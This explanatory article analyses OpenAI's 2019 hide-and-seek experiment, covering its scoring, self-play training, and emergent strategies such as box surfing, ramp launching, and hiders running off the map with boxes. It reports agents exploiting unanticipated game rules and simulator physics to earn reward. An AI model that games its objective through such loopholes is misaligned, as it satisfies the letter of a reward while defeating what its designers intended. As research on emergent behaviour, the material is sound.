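# Box surfing, ramp launching and out-of-bounds exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment

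## What is the hide-and-seek game, and what were the agents rewarded for?

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek against each other hundreds of millions of times. The agents at first moved more or less aimlessly, but with practice they learned to build shelters out of boxes and use ramps to get over walls. Some of what they did surprised the people who had built the game. Seekers rode on boxes and launched themselves off ramps, while hiders ran off the map or removed the ramps from the play area. Whether these tricks count as clever play or as faults in the game that the agents happened to find depends a good deal on what the rules allowed and what earned points.

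Seven researchers are credited with the work: Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider, Todor Markov, Yi Wu, Glenn Powell, Bob McGrew and Igor Mordatch. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, they wanted to observe how competition between two teams would drive agents to find and use tools. Other researchers had already taught agents to use tools, but mostly by making tool use the goal. The OpenAI team rewarded only hiding and finding, so an agent would use a tool only if it helped its team. In Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), Baker said they chose hide-and-seek as a fun place to start, mostly because the rules are simple. Wu told Synced that researchers needed a setting richer than the flat particle worlds then in use but less complicated than the video game StarCraft.

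### The world and what an agent can do in it

One game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes (at least three of them elongated), two movable ramps, and randomly arranged walls and rooms. Agents can push the boxes and ramps but not the walls. (Quanta Magazine reports that agents can push walls too, but OpenAI describes the walls as immovable.) The seekers cannot move during the preparation phase, which is the first 40% of the episode, or 96 steps. This gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the boxes and ramps.

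The hide-and-seek world runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine, which is a program that calculates how bodies move when forces act on them. The name stands for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", according to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software. Roboti LLC originally developed MuJoCo, and Google DeepMind bought it in 2021, two years after the experiment. It determines all the physics in the game, including whether a push shifts a box, whether a ramp bears an agent's weight and whether a wall stops a moving body. Its contacts are "soft", meaning that two touching bodies can overlap a little while the engine calculates the forces that push them apart. Walls can therefore stop bodies only within the limits of that calculation.

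An agent has three kinds of action:

- It can move, by applying a force to its own body.
- It can grab, which binds it to the nearest object in reach for as long as it keeps hold. The simulator then keeps the object at the distance and angle it had from the agent when the grab began, so that the two travel together.
- It can lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a seeker can do nothing about a box that a hider has locked.

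The agents have no action for jumping, climbing or building, so to get over a wall, an agent must use these three actions and whatever objects are nearby.

Each agent receives numerical information, not images, about itself, the other agents and the objects. It receives information about another agent or an object only when that agent or object is in front of it with a clear line of sight, so a seeker gets no information about a hider behind a box. Teammates share a score, but each agent acts only on its own observations and memory.

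### The score

After the preparation phase, the reward at each step depends only on whether any seeker can see any hider. All members of a team receive the same reward.

| Part of the episode | Each hider gets | Each seeker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 96 (preparation) | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 97 to 240, when no seeker sees a hider | +1 | −1 |
| Steps 97 to 240, when a seeker sees at least one hider | −1 | +1 |

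That leaves 240 − 96 = 144 steps that count. If the hiders stay out of sight for *h* of them, each hider finishes with *h* − (144 − *h*) = 2*h* − 144 points, and each seeker with the negative of that. Totals run from −144 to +144. If a fort keeps the hiders out of sight for 100 steps and then falls, leaving a hider in view for the remaining 44, each hider gets 56 points and each seeker gets −56. Agents also lose points from these totals if they go too far outside the play area.

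The score builds up step by step, so agents benefit from learning to gain even a few steps. A seeker that breaks into a fort ten steps sooner gains twenty points, because ten steps change from −1 to +1. A hider that delays the seekers by ten steps gains the same amount. Even a team that is losing badly can therefore still improve its score a little. Quanta Magazine's summary, in which seekers lose a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round, makes it sound as if each game is scored only once.

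The team reward also pushes hiders to cooperate. If two hiders are concealed and the third is standing in the open, all three get −1, the same as if nobody had hidden. The preparation phase scores zero, so hiding during it affects the reward only through where the hiders and the objects are at step 97.

Agents get no points for exploring or for touching, moving or locking boxes and ramps. A hider earns the same +1 whether it breaks the line of sight with a shelter or in a way the designers never anticipated. The claim that competition alone produced tool use needs qualification, because the researchers put ramps in the world, let the agents grab and lock objects, and froze the seekers for long enough to make building feasible. They even expected the agents to make forts.

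### How the agents learned

Training adjusts the policy, the neural network that turns an agent's observations into actions. The policy learns by self-play, in which agents play against copies of themselves, so each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), repeatedly estimates which actions led to more reward than expected and makes the policy slightly more likely to choose them.

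Six months before the OpenAI work, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind set out a theory of why this sort of arrangement might keep producing new behavior, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They begin with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board. Once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn, and making the player cleverer requires a new game. If an opponent places white stones on the same board, the game stays challenging for longer because each player is an obstacle for the other.

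Competition between learning agents can produce what researchers call an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a learner can build up to something hard. In an autocurriculum, the learners generate the series themselves. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best reply changes too, and its old strategy stops working. The second player then has to learn both a new strategy and how to carry it out with elementary actions. To block a doorway, for example, a hider has to find the particular sequence of pushes, grabs and locks that gets a box there in time. The players don't need to be rewarded for experimenting. Each pursues whatever scores best at the moment, and this leads to new behavior because the opponent keeps changing what scores best.

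Self-play fits this well because the opponent is always about the right strength, but it does not guarantee progress. Leibo and colleagues point to rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one and loses to another, so players who adapt to each other can cycle forever. Learners can also forget how to beat an old strategy, which then comes back. A long run of self-play might therefore keep changing the players' strategies while producing very few new ones.

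The score also makes it hard to tell which of these is happening. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a hider's average score can stay flat whether both teams are improving enormously or have stopped improving. OpenAI therefore calls reward an insufficient measure of progress in such games. Statistics on how far objects move help somewhat, but they can also be ambiguous, so somebody still has to look at what the agents are doing.

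The researchers also trained agents without competition, using count-based exploration, in which an agent keeps a tally of the situations it has been in and is rewarded for reaching rare ones. In one version the tally covered only the positions of the boxes, so the agents had a more direct incentive to move boxes than the hide-and-seek agents did. They moved them, but in a way OpenAI describes as seemingly undirected, and as the researchers included more information in the tally, the agents did less of interest with the objects. This is decent evidence that competition gave direction to the agents' use of objects. It is weaker evidence that competition is a better training method in general, because the comparison rested partly on which behavior people found easier to interpret, and hiding is already familiar to people.

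Some outsiders were unimpressed, including Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here" and asked whether the results should surprise people, since self-taught programs had already devised strong strategies in the video games Dota and StarCraft. He was right about the methods, because OpenAI had used the same algorithms and training infrastructure for its Dota program. Hide-and-seek differed because its objects had physical properties but no assigned purpose, so the agents had to learn what a ramp could be used for.

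### The first four stages

The researchers divided what followed into six stages, each a strategy that counters the one before. The episode counts below are approximate and come from Quanta Magazine.

In stage 1, the agents first ran back and forth, then the hiders learned to flee and the seekers learned to chase them. Neither side put the objects to use.

Stage 2, fort building, appeared after about 25 million episodes. Hiders moved boxes against doorways to keep the seekers out, or combined boxes and walls into a shelter. The preparation phase made this possible, because without it a seeker would see a hider carrying a box and move to intercept it. According to Synced, hiders in the more complicated versions of the environment learned to build sturdier forts with the elongated boxes.

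The seekers needed roughly another 75 million episodes to learn how to get into the fort. In stage 3, ramp use, they pushed a ramp up to the edge of the fort, climbed it and jumped in. This took a long chain of steps, and the seekers earned nothing for intermediate ones such as moving a ramp halfway to a wall. They were rewarded only when a hider came into view.

The hiders learned stage 4, ramp defense, in only about 10 million more episodes. During the preparation phase, while the seekers were still frozen, they brought a ramp inside the fort, pushed it to the far edge of the playing field and locked it there, or just locked it in place. They probably needed far fewer episodes than the seekers' 75 million because they had been carrying and locking boxes since stage 2, and the new strategy largely applied the same skills to ramps.

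These counts depend on the training set-up, including the batch size, which is the amount of experience the algorithm processes in each update. At or above a batch size of about 32,000, larger batches let agents reach ramp defense in much less real time, though in a similar number of episodes. At 8,000 and 16,000, agents didn't reach it within the episodes the researchers had allotted. Someone who ran only the smaller batches might have concluded that strategies stop developing once seekers climb over walls, or earlier. According to Synced, agents in the most complex version of the game needed three to four days of training to go through the full sequence, using 4,000 CPUs and 16 GPUs.

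None of these first four stages surprised the team. The researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts, and the ramp strategies follow fairly naturally once there are forts to get into. Ramp defense also looked like a likely end to the contest, since the boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, the agents could not jump, and seekers could not unlock what the hiders had locked. After about 110 million episodes, the researchers suspected that it was the last stage.

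## How does box surfing work, and how did hiders answer it?

After the hiders learned ramp defense, seekers could no longer move the locked ramps, but they could still run up them. The hiders had built their fort away from the ramps, so climbing a ramp didn't get seekers inside. In box surfing, the fifth stage, a seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the top of the ramp onto the box, took hold of it and rode it across the floor to the fort.

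### One ride from start to finish

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the main paper on the experiment, describe one surfing episode snapshot by snapshot. It has a single hider. During the preparation phase the hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. Once the seeker can move, it does the following:

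1. It grabs a square box that the hider has left unlocked and drags it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It lets go, runs up the ramp and crosses from the top of the ramp onto the box.
3. It grabs the box again, which is now underneath it.
4. It moves toward the fort while holding on, and the box slides along the floor with the seeker on top.
5. At the edge of the fort it lets go and drops inside.

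Baker and colleagues write that the seeker "jumps" onto the box and into the fort. Agents have no jump action, so the seeker must run off the end of the ramp and later off the edge of the box. They also don't say when the seeker lets go, but this follows from the rules. A grab keeps the agent and the object at a fixed distance and angle from each other, so a seeker that kept its grip could not climb onto the box in step 2 or leave it in step 5.

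The seeker needs the ramp only to get onto the box. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb without one, because the move action pushes an agent horizontally and never upward. On a slope at angle θ, a horizontal push *F* contributes a force of *F* cos θ up the slope, while the agent's weight contributes *mg* sin θ down it. If a 10-kilogram agent is pushed with 150 newtons on a 30-degree ramp, and gravity is 10 m/s², it gets about 130 newtons up the slope against 50 newtons of weight, which is enough to climb even with a fair amount of friction. (These numbers, and the ones below, are illustrative and are not the simulator's settings.) The side of a box is a 90-degree slope, where cos θ is zero, so the agent just presses against the box and stays on the floor.

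Once the seeker is on top of the box, it stays at that height while it surfs. According to Quanta Magazine, this let seekers move while seeing over walls. Seekers score whenever a hider is in view, so a surfing seeker may earn points before it drops into the fort, or without dropping in.

Suppose the hiders would otherwise stay out of sight until the end, but a surfing seeker gets them in view from step 181 onward. Each seeker's reward then changes from −1 to +1 per step for the last 60 steps, a gain of 120 points out of a possible range of 288. To do this, the seeker has 84 steps, from step 97 to step 180, to find a loose box, drag it to the ramp and ride it back. A ramp at the far edge of the play area makes both trips longer, so ramp defense still delayed seekers somewhat after it had stopped keeping them out.

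### Why the box moves

Surfing depends on two rules that look harmless separately. One concerns the move action and the other concerns the grab.

The simulator represents each agent as a sphere. The move action applies a horizontal force to the sphere and a torque that turns it. Baker and colleagues explain that the force acts whether or not the agent is on the ground. A person walks by pushing backward on the floor, which pushes the person forward, but the simulator applies the force directly to the agent, so the agent can move without pushing against anything.

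OpenAI published the code for building these worlds as *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The code implements grabbing and locking as "wrappers", layers of game rules around the physics simulation. The grab rule measures how far the agent is from each object, picks the nearest one within reach and switches on a weld, a constraint that holds the two bodies together. The distance test doesn't distinguish between a box beside the agent and one under it. The weld lets a seeker pull a box along and, if the seeker is on top of the box, also keeps the seeker from sliding off.

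Baker and colleagues add that agents can grab only objects in front of them, but they do not explain how a seeker can then grab the box it is standing on. Presumably the seeker stands a little off-center and faces the middle of the box.

An agent can move and grab in the same time step, and surfing requires both. To work out the motion, let *F* be the outside push on the seeker, *m* the seeker's mass, *M* the mass of the box, μ the coefficient of friction between the box and the floor, and *g* gravity. Let *T* be the total horizontal force that the seeker passes on to the box, through the grab and through contact with the top of the box. Then:

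- For the box, *T* − μ(*m* + *M*)*g* = *Ma*. The friction depends on both masses because the floor carries the seeker's weight as well as the box's.
- For the seeker, *F* − *T* = *ma*. The box pulls back on the seeker exactly as hard as the seeker pulls on the box.

Adding these two equations removes *T* and leaves the acceleration of the pair:

*a* = (*F* − μ(*m* + *M*)*g*) / (*m* + *M*)

If a 10-kilogram seeker on a 20-kilogram box pushes with 150 newtons and μ = 0.3, friction is 0.3 × 30 × 10 = 90 newtons, and the pair accelerates at (150 − 90) / 30 = 2 m/s². Starting from rest with no other resistance, they would cover 9 meters, half the width of the 18-meter square, in three seconds.

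A real rider has the force *T* but not the force *F*. Someone who stands on a crate and pushes it forward is pushed backward just as hard. These two forces cancel for the rider and crate taken together, and the only horizontal force left is friction from the floor, which cannot start a crate gliding. People can shuffle a chair across a room while sitting on it by jerking their weight about, but the floor supplies the outside force for each small hop. To glide smoothly across the room, the rider needs a push from someone else.

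If a seeker on the floor next to the box has the same coefficient of friction as the box, dragging the box produces the same acceleration as surfing on it. In both cases, the floor carries the same total weight and the same push moves the same total mass.

| Situation | Outside push | Friction | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker on the floor, dragging the box | 150 N | 90 N | 2 m/s² |
| Seeker on top of the box, holding it | 150 N | 90 N | 2 m/s² |
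| Real person on a crate, shoving it | none | holds the crate still | 0 |

Dragging a box and riding it are nearly the same physically, so a seeker that can drag a box with some force to spare can also ride it. If agents slide more easily than boxes do, riding is somewhat slower because the rider adds weight to the box.

This is probably why the designers did not anticipate surfing. A push with no physical source had moved every agent since the first episode, but it looked like walking as long as the agents stayed on the floor. It looked strange only when an agent stood on something it was also holding. Cutting off the push whenever an agent left the floor would presumably have prevented surfing, but the designers left the rule as it was.

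### Why surfing appeared so late

Baker and colleagues report that surfing emerged after a total of 380 million training episodes. Quanta Magazine gives almost 390 million, which is close enough because a new strategy spreads gradually and has no exact starting date. *Ready or Not*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives around 450 million, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. That figure may instead refer to the hiders' answer to surfing, which Quanta Magazine places at 458 million episodes.

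On the paper's figures, the seekers took roughly twice as long to find surfing as both teams had taken to get through all four earlier stages. Baker and colleagues report that, with the default settings, the agents reached ramp defense after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours, or about 3.9 million episodes an hour. At that pace, surfing would arrive after about 98 hours and the hiders' answer after about 118. This fits with what Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Thor Benson for *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* (2019). He said the whole run of nearly 500 million games took five days, with about 4,000 games going on at once. So after the hiders had apparently won, the researchers had to leave the machines running for more than two and a half days before anything new happened.

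The physics that makes surfing possible did not change during training. What changed was whether surfing was worth the trouble.

In stage 1 there were no forts, so seekers could simply run after the hiders. In stage 2 there were forts, which seekers could have entered either by surfing or by pushing a ramp against the fort and running up it. They found the ramp method in stage 3 and didn't need another while it worked. Surfing also requires a ramp, plus a box, a second climb and a ride. While the ramps were free, a seeker that tried surfing would usually have arrived later and scored less than one that brought a ramp directly to the fort, so training would have discouraged early attempts.

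Once the hiders locked the ramps far from the fort, the quick method scored nothing. The best method left was a slow one that let a seeker see the hiders for the last part of the episode, so in a sense the hiders gave seekers a reason to surf. Seekers could still climb onto a box from a ramp locked at the edge of the play area, which they couldn't do if the hiders had brought the ramp inside the fort.

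A simpler version of the game, which Baker and colleagues call the quadrant environment, supports this account. It has one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp, which agents cannot lock. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room and block the doors with the boxes. That left the seekers outside with no ramp to climb and no spare box to ride, and the progression the researchers report ends with this ramp defense. The result is what one would expect if surfing needs a ramp the seekers can reach and an unlocked box, but it is not a controlled test, because the quadrant game differs from the main one in other ways, including its fixed interior walls.

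The seekers had a reason to surf, but surfing was hard to learn because, like ramp use, it took a long sequence of actions that earned no reward until the end. They already knew how to drag heavy objects and run up ramps. They still had to learn to take a box away from the fort to a ramp they couldn't move, and to hold on to the box while standing on it.

A second neural network, the critic, helps seekers learn such chains of actions by estimating how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Suppose a seeker ends up on a box near a fort, more or less by accident, and sees a hider. The critic's estimate for being on top of a box goes up, so training makes the actions that get a seeker onto a box more likely. The same thing can then happen for the earlier step of dragging a box to a ramp. This is how the method works in general, and nobody has published a record of the first successful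 ride.

The critic mattered a great deal in hide-and-seek. During training, Baker and colleagues gave it access to the complete state of the game, including everything hidden from the agent whose prospects it was estimating. The policy did not have this access. When they restricted the critic to what that agent could observe, the agents never got past ramp use to ramp defense or surfing on the same computing budget.

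The researchers write that they were surprised when two more stages followed ramp defense, after the seekers seemed to have run out of tools. Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We were definitely surprised by things like that, like box surfing." He told Benson that surfing had probably surprised the team most. The team was also surprised that the move was possible at all. In *Emergent tool use*, the post that announced the work, OpenAI wrote that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The designers had written the move and grab rules but had not worked out what they would do in combination.

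### Locking every box

The hiders responded by locking the boxes too, a strategy called surf defense. In the example Baker and colleagues describe, the hiders use the preparation phase to lock all the ramps and boxes and then build a fort out of three boxes. The seekers can still run up the ramps, but they have no unlocked box to step onto and ride, so they do not get in for the rest of the episode.

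Quanta Magazine dates this sixth stage to 458 million episodes, roughly 70 million after surfing appeared. The hiders again took less time to find a defense than the seekers had taken to find the attack, but more than the about 10 million episodes they had needed for ramp defense. The longer delay seems odd at first, because the hiders had been locking boxes since stage 2.

A likely explanation is that surf defense works fully only when hiders lock every box, because a seeker needs just one to surf. If hiders lock six boxes out of seven, the seeker may have to go farther for the last one, but it can still surf. Suppose hiders lock each box with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. They would lock every box in 73% of episodes with three boxes (0.9³), but in only 39% with nine (0.9⁹). So a hider that gets a little better at locking boxes will often see no benefit, which makes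 the habit harder to learn.

The hiders also have little time. The arena contains three to nine boxes and two ramps, so they have five to eleven movable objects to deal with in the 96 steps of the preparation phase. Dividing those steps evenly gives the following time per object.

| Hiders | Steps available to the team | Steps per object, 5 objects | Steps per object, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
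| 1 | 96 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 192 | 38 | 17 |
| 3 | 288 | 58 | 26 |

In those steps, a hider must get within a short distance of each object, with walls in the way, and face it before locking it. The hiders must also move some of the boxes to the fort before locking them, and every hider must be inside it when the seekers start to move. A lone hider with eleven objects has fewer than nine steps for each, including the walk from one to the next.

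The lock may also cause trouble. The released code offers several kinds of lock. In the one that matches the game's rule, a locked object unlocks if any member of the team that locked it is within reach and not choosing the lock action at that moment. A hider that runs past a teammate's locked box on its way to the fort could therefore unlock it. The hiders had to learn when to keep the lock action on, as well as where to go.

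Baker and colleagues found that, compared with a lone hider, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase and teams of three locked 36% more.

The researchers take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labor and achieve something a smaller team could not. The claim is plausible, since they also observed hiders separately fetching their own boxes when building a fort. But the percentages don't establish it, because three hiders that ignored each other and each locked whatever was nearest would also lock more boxes than one. A team of three has three times as many steps as a lone hider but locks only about a third more boxes. Part of the reason must be that the number of boxes is limited. In an episode with only three, a lone hider may lock them all, leaving nothing for extra hiders to add. Hiders may also get in each other's way or go for the same box. Figures broken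 down by the number of boxes in play would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives only the averages.

*Ready or Not* calls surf defense the "final, unbeatable strategy". It was the last new strategy to appear, and it seems unbeatable when hiders carry it out fully with a sound fort. Baker and colleagues note, however, that the hiders' average reward across all episodes kept falling even after they discovered surf defense. They think this is likely because teams of one or two hiders often lack the time to lock every box.

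The time budget makes this a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by lengthening the preparation phase or comparing the reward of lone hiders with that of teams of three. The seekers also kept training throughout, so they may have become faster at surfing when a box was free, or better at catching hiders who were late getting into their fort.

Baker and colleagues also put trained agents into arenas with more boxes than they had met in training. The hiders' performance was "remarkably stable", with only a slow decline. If hiders were losing because they ran out of time to lock boxes, more boxes should hurt them, but the result is still compatible with that guess because seekers need only one loose box to surf. A small team with nine boxes probably leaves at least one loose already, so a tenth or eleventh loose box saves the seekers some walking but otherwise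 changes little.

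## How did seekers launch themselves off ramps?

Besides surfing on boxes, seekers learned to launch themselves off ramps, which is not one of the six stages. A seeker runs at a wall where there is a ramp and flies upward. In stage 3, a seeker instead drags a ramp to a fort, runs up it and drops inside. A launched seeker presumably rises above the ramp, while a climbing seeker only has to reach the top and keep going. The two are easy to confuse because Baker and colleagues write that seekers "jump" over obstacles in stage 3.

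### The clip and its caption

According to OpenAI, seekers can launch themselves when they "run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle". OpenAI gave this explanation in a one-sentence caption to a short clip and tweeted both on September 17, 2019. The Sociable, a technology news site, reproduced the tweet. The current text of OpenAI's blog post lacks the captions, but Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, copied them when the post was new. Packt Hub's list of four surprising behaviors has launching under "Ramp exploitation (seekers)", separate from the hiders' trick of removing ramps.

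In the caption, "the right angle" most naturally means a suitable angle, but Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* misquotes it as "a right angle", which means 90 degrees. It is unclear from the caption whether the ramp is already at the wall or the seeker carries it there, and whether the wall helps throw the seeker upward or is just the obstacle it wants to get over.

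OpenAI's caption for launching doesn't explain the cause or mention a fault in the simulator, though OpenAI did blame contact physics for ramp removal. Its main tweet about the experiment described agents using tools "to break our simulated physics", and Baker and colleagues mention agents exploiting "inaccuracies of the physics simulations", but neither identifies the tricks involved. Launching may be a simulator error, or it may be roughly what a ramp would do to any fast-moving ball.

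### How MuJoCo keeps bodies apart

To see which errors are possible, it helps to know how the physics engine handles contact. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, describes the current version, including features added in September 2026. It is therefore a guide to the general method and not to the settings OpenAI used in 2019. When two bodies meet, the engine does roughly the following:

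1. It measures the distance between their surfaces. The distance is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap.
2. It works out how fast the bodies ought to accelerate away from each other. The target is −*bv* − *kr*, where *r* is the distance, *v* is the speed at which the distance is growing, *k* is a stiffness and *b* is a damping coefficient. Overlap makes *r* negative, so the stiffness term pushes the bodies apart. The damping term slows their relative motion, as a shock absorber does.
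3. It runs a solver, an algorithm that looks for a set of forces satisfying all the contacts and other constraints together as well as possible. The solver improves its answer in rounds, and the engine usually stops it before the answer is exact.
4. It uses the resulting accelerations to move everything forward by a short time step, *h*, and starts again.

An engine typically takes several physics steps for each action an agent chooses, so the physics step *h* is different from the 240 time steps in an episode.

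The contacts are soft because the solver does not have to reach the target in step 2 exactly. A setting between 0 and 1, called impedance or *d*, controls how close it gets. In the simplest case, the acceleration is *d* times the target plus (1 − *d*) times the acceleration the body would have had without the contact. According to the documentation for Genesis World, another simulator that uses this method, it tolerates small violations in exchange for stability at large time steps.

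Even on a flat floor, pushing an object sideways can make it rise if the surface is soft. The object sinks in slightly while at rest, and according to MuJoCo's documentation it should "move up a bit" when a sideways push makes it start to slide. MuJoCo's developers regard this as realistic because real materials also deform slightly.

Leaning on a wall probably stores far too little energy to explain launching. Suppose the 10-kilogram seeker from the surfing example pushes into a wall with 150 newtons, *d* is 0.9 and *k* is 1,000 per second squared. Without the wall, the seeker would accelerate at 15 m/s². It comes to rest against the wall when 0.9 × 1,000 × overlap equals 0.1 × 15, which gives an overlap of 1.7 millimeters. If the push suddenly stopped, the contact would move the seeker away at no more than about 5 centimeters per second.

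### From a horizontal push to upward motion

Nobody appears to have published a physical analysis of the clip, so the following explanation is inferred from the game's rules and MuJoCo's documentation. The numbers are again illustrative, and friction is left out.

Seen from the side, the wall is a vertical line on the right. The ramp is a triangle with its tall side against the wall and its slope rising from the floor on the left. The seeker is a ball running in from the left. Without the wall, a fast seeker might push an unlocked ramp along the floor, but here the wall blocks it.

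The seeker pushes horizontally to the right. A surface without friction can push back only perpendicular to itself, so the slope pushes the seeker up and to the left. The leftward part works against the seeker's run, and the upward part lifts it. For a slope at angle θ, the upward acceleration is:

sin θ × (*F* cos θ / *m* − *g* sin θ)

With *F* = 150 newtons, *m* = 10 kilograms and *g* = 10 m/s², this comes to 2.3 m/s² at 10 degrees, 4.0 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 50 degrees. Above about 56 degrees, the push can't hold the seeker up against its weight. The best angle for these numbers is about 28 degrees, because a shallower slope turns less of the motion upward and a steeper one blocks more of the run.

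By "the right angle", OpenAI might have meant the direction from which the seeker runs at the ramp. The seeker can't change the ramp's shape, but it can change this direction. If it crosses a 30-degree slope at 60 degrees to the straight uphill line, it climbs at only about 16 degrees. The seeker, or whoever last moved the ramp, has to line up the ramp with the run.

Suppose the 30-degree slope is 2 meters long and 1 meter high. A seeker that starts from rest at the bottom reaches the top with an upward speed of 2.8 m/s and rises 0.4 meters above the ramp. If it reaches the bottom running at 5 m/s, it rises 0.6 meters above the ramp, even if the impact removes the part of its velocity directed into the slope. A wall just beyond the top would stop its horizontal motion but not its upward motion, so the seeker would go more or less straight up.

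A seeker can launch itself off a ramp even if the simulator makes no error. The same unusual push that makes box surfing possible lets the ball-shaped seeker accelerate hard up the slope without grip.

### Where extra energy could come from

A simulator error is needed to explain the launch only if the seeker rises higher than its push could lift it. In the example, pushing with 150 newtons over a horizontal distance of 1.73 meters supplies 260 joules. Lifting 10 kilograms by one meter takes 100 joules, so a seeker starting from rest could rise at most 2.6 meters above its starting height, even if all the work went into lifting it. Anything higher would mean that the engine had created energy. OpenAI did not publish the seeker's speed, its height or the force behind it, so we can't tell from the caption whether this happened.

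The finite time step is one plausible source of the launch. The engine updates positions in discrete steps, so a fast body can be well inside a surface before the engine first responds. For example, if each physics step lasts 0.01 seconds, a seeker moving into a slope at 5 m/s can go from just touching it to overlapping it by 5 centimeters in one step.

Suppose the contact behaves like an undamped spring with a stiffness per unit mass of 30,000 s⁻². At an overlap of 0.05 meters, the spring accelerates the seeker outward at 1,500 m/s². Over the next 0.01-second step, this changes the seeker's velocity by 15 m/s, from 5 m/s inward to 10 m/s outward. The seeker leaves with twice the speed and four times the kinetic energy it arrived with.

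A real spring of this kind would have stopped the seeker at an overlap of about 2.9 centimeters and pushed it back out at 5 m/s. The simulation's coarse time step carried the seeker deeper than that, so the spring released more energy than the seeker's motion had put into it. On a 30-degree slope, the extra velocity points mostly upward.

MuJoCo's developers designed the engine to avoid this. They write that plain spring-damper contacts are prone to instability, partly because such models ignore the other forces on a body. MuJoCo's solver takes those forces into account, including an agent's push. The developers also describe a safeguard in a new time-stepping method, which replaces contact springs that are too stiff for the time step because they would "rebound on impact". The bare-spring example therefore shows how a simulator can create energy, but not that OpenAI's simulator did.

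Stopping the solver early could matter more if the seeker is holding the ramp. If the seeker runs at a wall with the ramp in front of it, the wall stops the ramp while the seeker keeps pushing. The engine then has to keep the seeker out of the ramp, the ramp out of the wall and the grab at its original length. It can't always satisfy all three exactly, so the soft constraints give way a little, and an unfinished calculation may balance them incorrectly. Because the seeker is a ball squeezed against a slope, it would move most easily upward.

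The engine also makes smaller approximations. It may place the point of contact only approximately for bodies with mesh shapes, which a wedge-shaped ramp might well have. It also leaves out a term for how the direction of a contact changes as the bodies move, which can happen quickly when a ball rolls over the edge of a ramp.

An experiment could separate these explanations. One could put a ramp against a wall in the released environment and repeat the same run with a shorter physics step. If the seeker rose just as high, the launch would be ordinary mechanics under an odd movement rule. If the height shrank toward what the push can supply, the coarse time step would be the cause. MuJoCo also has an optional check that records at each step how far the solver is from a consistent answer, and a jump in that figure at launch would suggest that the solver was responsible.

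### What launching adds to climbing

Tech Monitor (2019) described seekers launching themselves for a bird's-eye view of their opponents, but this is the journalist's interpretation and isn't in OpenAI's caption. Because the score is added up at each step, even a brief look over a wall raises the seeker's score if it is facing the right way. Its view covers only a 135-degree cone.

A launch may also get the seeker over the wall, because the move action works in midair and lets the seeker push itself sideways. In the 30-degree example without a run-up, the seeker takes about 0.28 seconds to fall from its highest point back to the level of the ramp's top. Accelerating sideways at 15 m/s², it could travel 0.6 meters in that time, enough to cross a thin wall if it had risen high enough to clear it.

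Launching would therefore help most where a wall is somewhat too high for a seeker to cross from the top of the ramp. It adds little where climbing already works, and a launched seeker soon falls, while one standing at the top of the ramp can keep looking.

Launching also does little against ramp defense. Suppose a fort has walls 1 meter high and a hider sits 1 meter behind one of them, with its center half a meter off the floor. A seeker 9 meters from that wall would have to rise to 5.5 meters to see the hider's center over the top. To get that high from a locked ramp at the far edge of the play area, a seeker would need a much stronger push than the ones in these examples. Surfing solved this problem because seekers stayed elevated as they moved to the fort. This may be why launching never became a stage of its own, though seekers may also have launched too rarely for hiders to learn a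 response.

### When, how often and in which version

OpenAI did not report when launching first appeared. Seekers most likely discovered it by accident after they had started running up ramps, since it uses nearly the same actions, but this is a guess. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved during training and how many were locked, but these statistics can't show when launching began because a seeker could fly over a wall without changing them.

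How often seekers launched themselves is also unknown. Baker and colleagues ran the main training three times with different random starting points, and all the runs in their plot follow the six-stage progression, but there is no similar record for launching. Trained seekers may have done it regularly, or the researchers may have caught it on video only a few times.

OpenAI also did not identify which of its several versions of the environment the clip shows. The move described in the caption requires both a wall and a ramp, so the clip could come from the main game, the simpler quadrant game or a version in which hiders earn extra reward for eating food. Two other food games are unlikely, since Baker and colleagues list only elongated boxes as movable objects there. The clip may also come from an earlier, unreleased version, because OpenAI introduced the surprising behaviors by mentioning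 lessons learned "along the way to this result".

It is also unclear whether anyone fixed ramp launching. OpenAI doesn't mention the trick or a fix in its notes on the released code. It has archived the code and expects no further updates.

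## How did hiders take themselves and the ramps out of the play area?

Seekers used surfing and launching to reach hiders inside the play area. Hiders found two ways to benefit from moving themselves or objects out of it. In endless running, a hider leaves with a box. Hiders can also take away the ramps that seekers need, which is called ramp removal. Endless running requires only a missing rule, not an error in the simulator, whereas ramp removal depends on how the simulator handles contact.

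### Running away with a box

According to the captions that Packt Hub copied, hiders in rare cases learn to take a box and run with it endlessly if agents get no explicit negative reward for leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues mention hiders "running away from the environment while shielding themselves with boxes".

Seekers can see a hider on open floor however far away it is, and its team can lose a point for each step it is seen, so the hider needs to bring its own cover.

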